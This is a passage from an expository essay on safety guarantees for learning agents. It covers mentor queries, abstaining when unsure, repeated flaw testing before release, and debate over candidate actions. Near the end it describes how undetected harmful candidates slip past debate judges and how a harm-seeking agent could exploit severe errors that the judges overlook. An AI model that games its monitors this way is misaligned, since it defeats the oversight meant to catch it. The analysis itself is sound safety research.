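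The agent must also measure distances correctly, so that it recognises when no recorded input is close. It doesn't need to know L or how the inputs are represented. Two commands may differ by one character even though one deletes a temporary folder and the other deletes everything. A measure that counts differing characters would treat them as neighbours, and local generalisation would then hold only with an enormous L. The 2025 paper compares the requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. If the developer trains a network to detect them, that network will also fail on some inputs.

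Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If every departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can guarantee this while rarely asking the mentor, even when inputs are random and the class has finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension.

The 2024 model also leaves out the benefits of acting, so avoiding catastrophe is the only aim. The 2025 extension covers agents that pursue a reward in a world where each action affects the next situation and some situations are inescapable. It compares the agent's full sequence of situations and actions with the one the mentor would have produced from the same start. Many earlier analyses compared the agent with the mentor only in the situations the agent reached. By that standard, an agent that has entered Hell performs perfectly from then on, because every action there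 is equally bad.

The agent can fall behind the mentor by choosing worse actions or by ending up in worse situations. An agent diverted into a bad situation can lose up to one unit of reward in each remaining decision, so the loss from diversions is at most the chance of a diversion multiplied by the number of decisions, T. Plaut and colleagues prove that the total loss is at most T + 1 times the bound on excess risk. If that bound approaches zero, the average loss per decision does too. The limit on this average falls as T<sup>−1/(2n+2)</sup>, where n is the number of values in each input. With n = 10 and T = 10⁹, it is still 39 per cent of the largest possible reward, before constants. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and they expect that collecting a set of demonstrations in advance would considerably reduce the number of questions.

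### Doing nothing when unsure

A company may have no mentor available but still have a safe way to do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of zero, or follow an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The policy is known to be beneficial on one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what the policy would have done.

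Caution is necessary, but it has limits. If inputs are so spread out that their average distance from the familiar one is infinite, an agent that always acts on its first input has infinite expected loss in some environments. Many standard bandit algorithms act this way because they begin by trying every option once.

Suppose that every input lies at distance T from the familiar one. The policy's reward might be 1 everywhere, or it might fall steadily to 1 − LT at that distance. The agent can't tell which without acting. A single attempt loses LT − 1 if the reward falls, while abstaining throughout gives up a total of T if it doesn't. Whether the agent acts or abstains, its possible loss grows linearly with T, the length of the run.

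Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that acts only within a trusted distance of the familiar input, and only where its evidence hasn't shown that acting is harmful. When the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, its average regret approaches zero. But its total regret may keep growing, and the trusted distance is larger for longer runs, which raises the largest loss the agent might risk. The result therefore suits a company that can put a price on every loss, but it doesn't keep the total probability of a catastrophe small. It also requires that doing nothing be safe, which is true of blocking most commands but not of letting go of the wheel on a motorway.

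### Running an imperfect tester many times

An average-case learner can also help without making high-stakes decisions itself, for example by testing another model for catastrophic failures before release. If the learner errs 10 per cent of the time, 10 per cent of its tests go wrong, which doesn't mean that the tested model fails on 10 per cent of its inputs. Christiano hoped to turn an average guarantee into a worst-case one in this way. If each test independently has a 10 per cent chance of missing an existing flaw, the chance that six tests all miss it is 10⁻⁶.

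Searching a model for flaws before release is attractive in high-stakes settings because the risk of missing a flaw arises once per release instead of at every decision. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a flaw, and the tester would miss it with probability 10⁻⁶, the chance of releasing a flawed model is 10⁻⁷, however many decisions the model later makes.

But six attempts by the same tester on the same model may be far from independent. Suppose the tester can never detect 5 per cent of flaws and misses the others about 5 per cent of the time. Its average miss rate on one attempt is still about 10 per cent, but six attempts only reduce that to about 5 per cent, and further attempts won't bring it below 5 per cent.

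A regret bound seems to remove the need for independence, because it limits the total number of misses whatever their pattern. With 1,000 units of unused regret, the tester could still miss 1,000 times in a row, and Christiano replied that the developer could run it 1,001 times. That is enough if some model in the comparison class would find the flaw on every attempt. If the best model finds it only 90 per cent of the time, the developer needs about 1,112 runs, because the bound allows the tester that model's misses in addition to the 1,000.

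The reply also requires the tester to keep learning during those runs, since a tester that has stopped learning can miss the same flaw 1,001 times. But to learn from its misses, the tester needs someone to correct them, and anyone who could correct every miss would already know about the flaw. Iterated amplification would avoid this problem if the tester could learn from feedback on the easier subtasks, so the argument depends on amplification working.

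The developer must also be able to recognise the one correct answer among 1,000 wrong ones. This is easy if the tester returns a failure input, because the developer can run the model on it and give the output to a judge. If the tester returns only "safe" or "unsafe", a single "unsafe" verdict among 1,000 "safe" ones looks like a false alarm.

The developer doesn't need to know the bound's exact value, because any reliable upper limit on the unused regret gives a sufficient number of runs. For weighted voting over a million candidates, with 10⁸ training decisions and zero regret so far, about 26,300 runs are enough, or 0.03 per cent of the number of training decisions. If the comparison class contains every setting of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the number rises to 5.6 billion runs, or 56 times the number of training decisions. For gradient descent on a large neural network,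 nobody has proved any limit, so no number of runs provides a guarantee. Christiano's reply is therefore correct for a known bound but doesn't work for the models he had in mind, unless experiments can replace the theorem.

A developer could directly measure how many flaws the tester can't find by planting 300 different flaws in copies of the model and letting the tester make ten attempts at each. If the tester finds them all, the 3/n rule implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 1 per cent of flaws of that kind escape ten attempts. Neither the average miss rate nor the regret bound shows this. To support a figure of 10⁻⁶, however, the developer would have to plant 3 million flaws, and the result would still be weak evidence about real flaws that differ from the planted ones.

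### Training on candidate actions

An agent can also use its tester during deployment, before each action. Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't operate in low-stakes settings, where online training can correct an error after it happens. One of their suggestions is to apply similar training to candidate actions instead of final ones. The agent would propose several actions, have them assessed through debate, and learn from the results before acting.

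This would keep the error rate among candidates below some limit ε even if the inputs changed, and more candidates could reduce the risk further. Suppose ε is 0.001. An agent that acts on its first idea makes about 1,000 errors in 10⁶ actions. If it proposes three candidates, their errors are independent, and debate always identifies a good one when there is one, the agent errs only when all three are bad, which has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per action. The chance of any error in 10⁶ actions is then about 0.1 per cent.

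Extra candidates have the opposite effect on errors that the debates don't detect. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is harmful in a way that makes it look better than any good action. The chance that at least one such candidate is present is 0.03 per cent with three candidates and about 1 per cent with 100. An agent that always takes the highest-rated candidate will take a harmful one whenever one is present. The developer could limit this by having the agent choose at random among all the candidates that pass, but the risk would still be about one in 10,000 per action, or an expected 100 harmful actions in 10⁶.

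Buhl and colleagues think the method might be enough to keep the error rate from drifting in deployment, but would only partly support the claim that the remaining errors can't add up to a catastrophe. They also suggest that human judges may be less likely to miss more severe errors, so the errors left over would be inconsequential. That may be true of honest mistakes, but the safety case also has to allow for an agent that wants to cause harm and would look for severe errors that the judges overlook.
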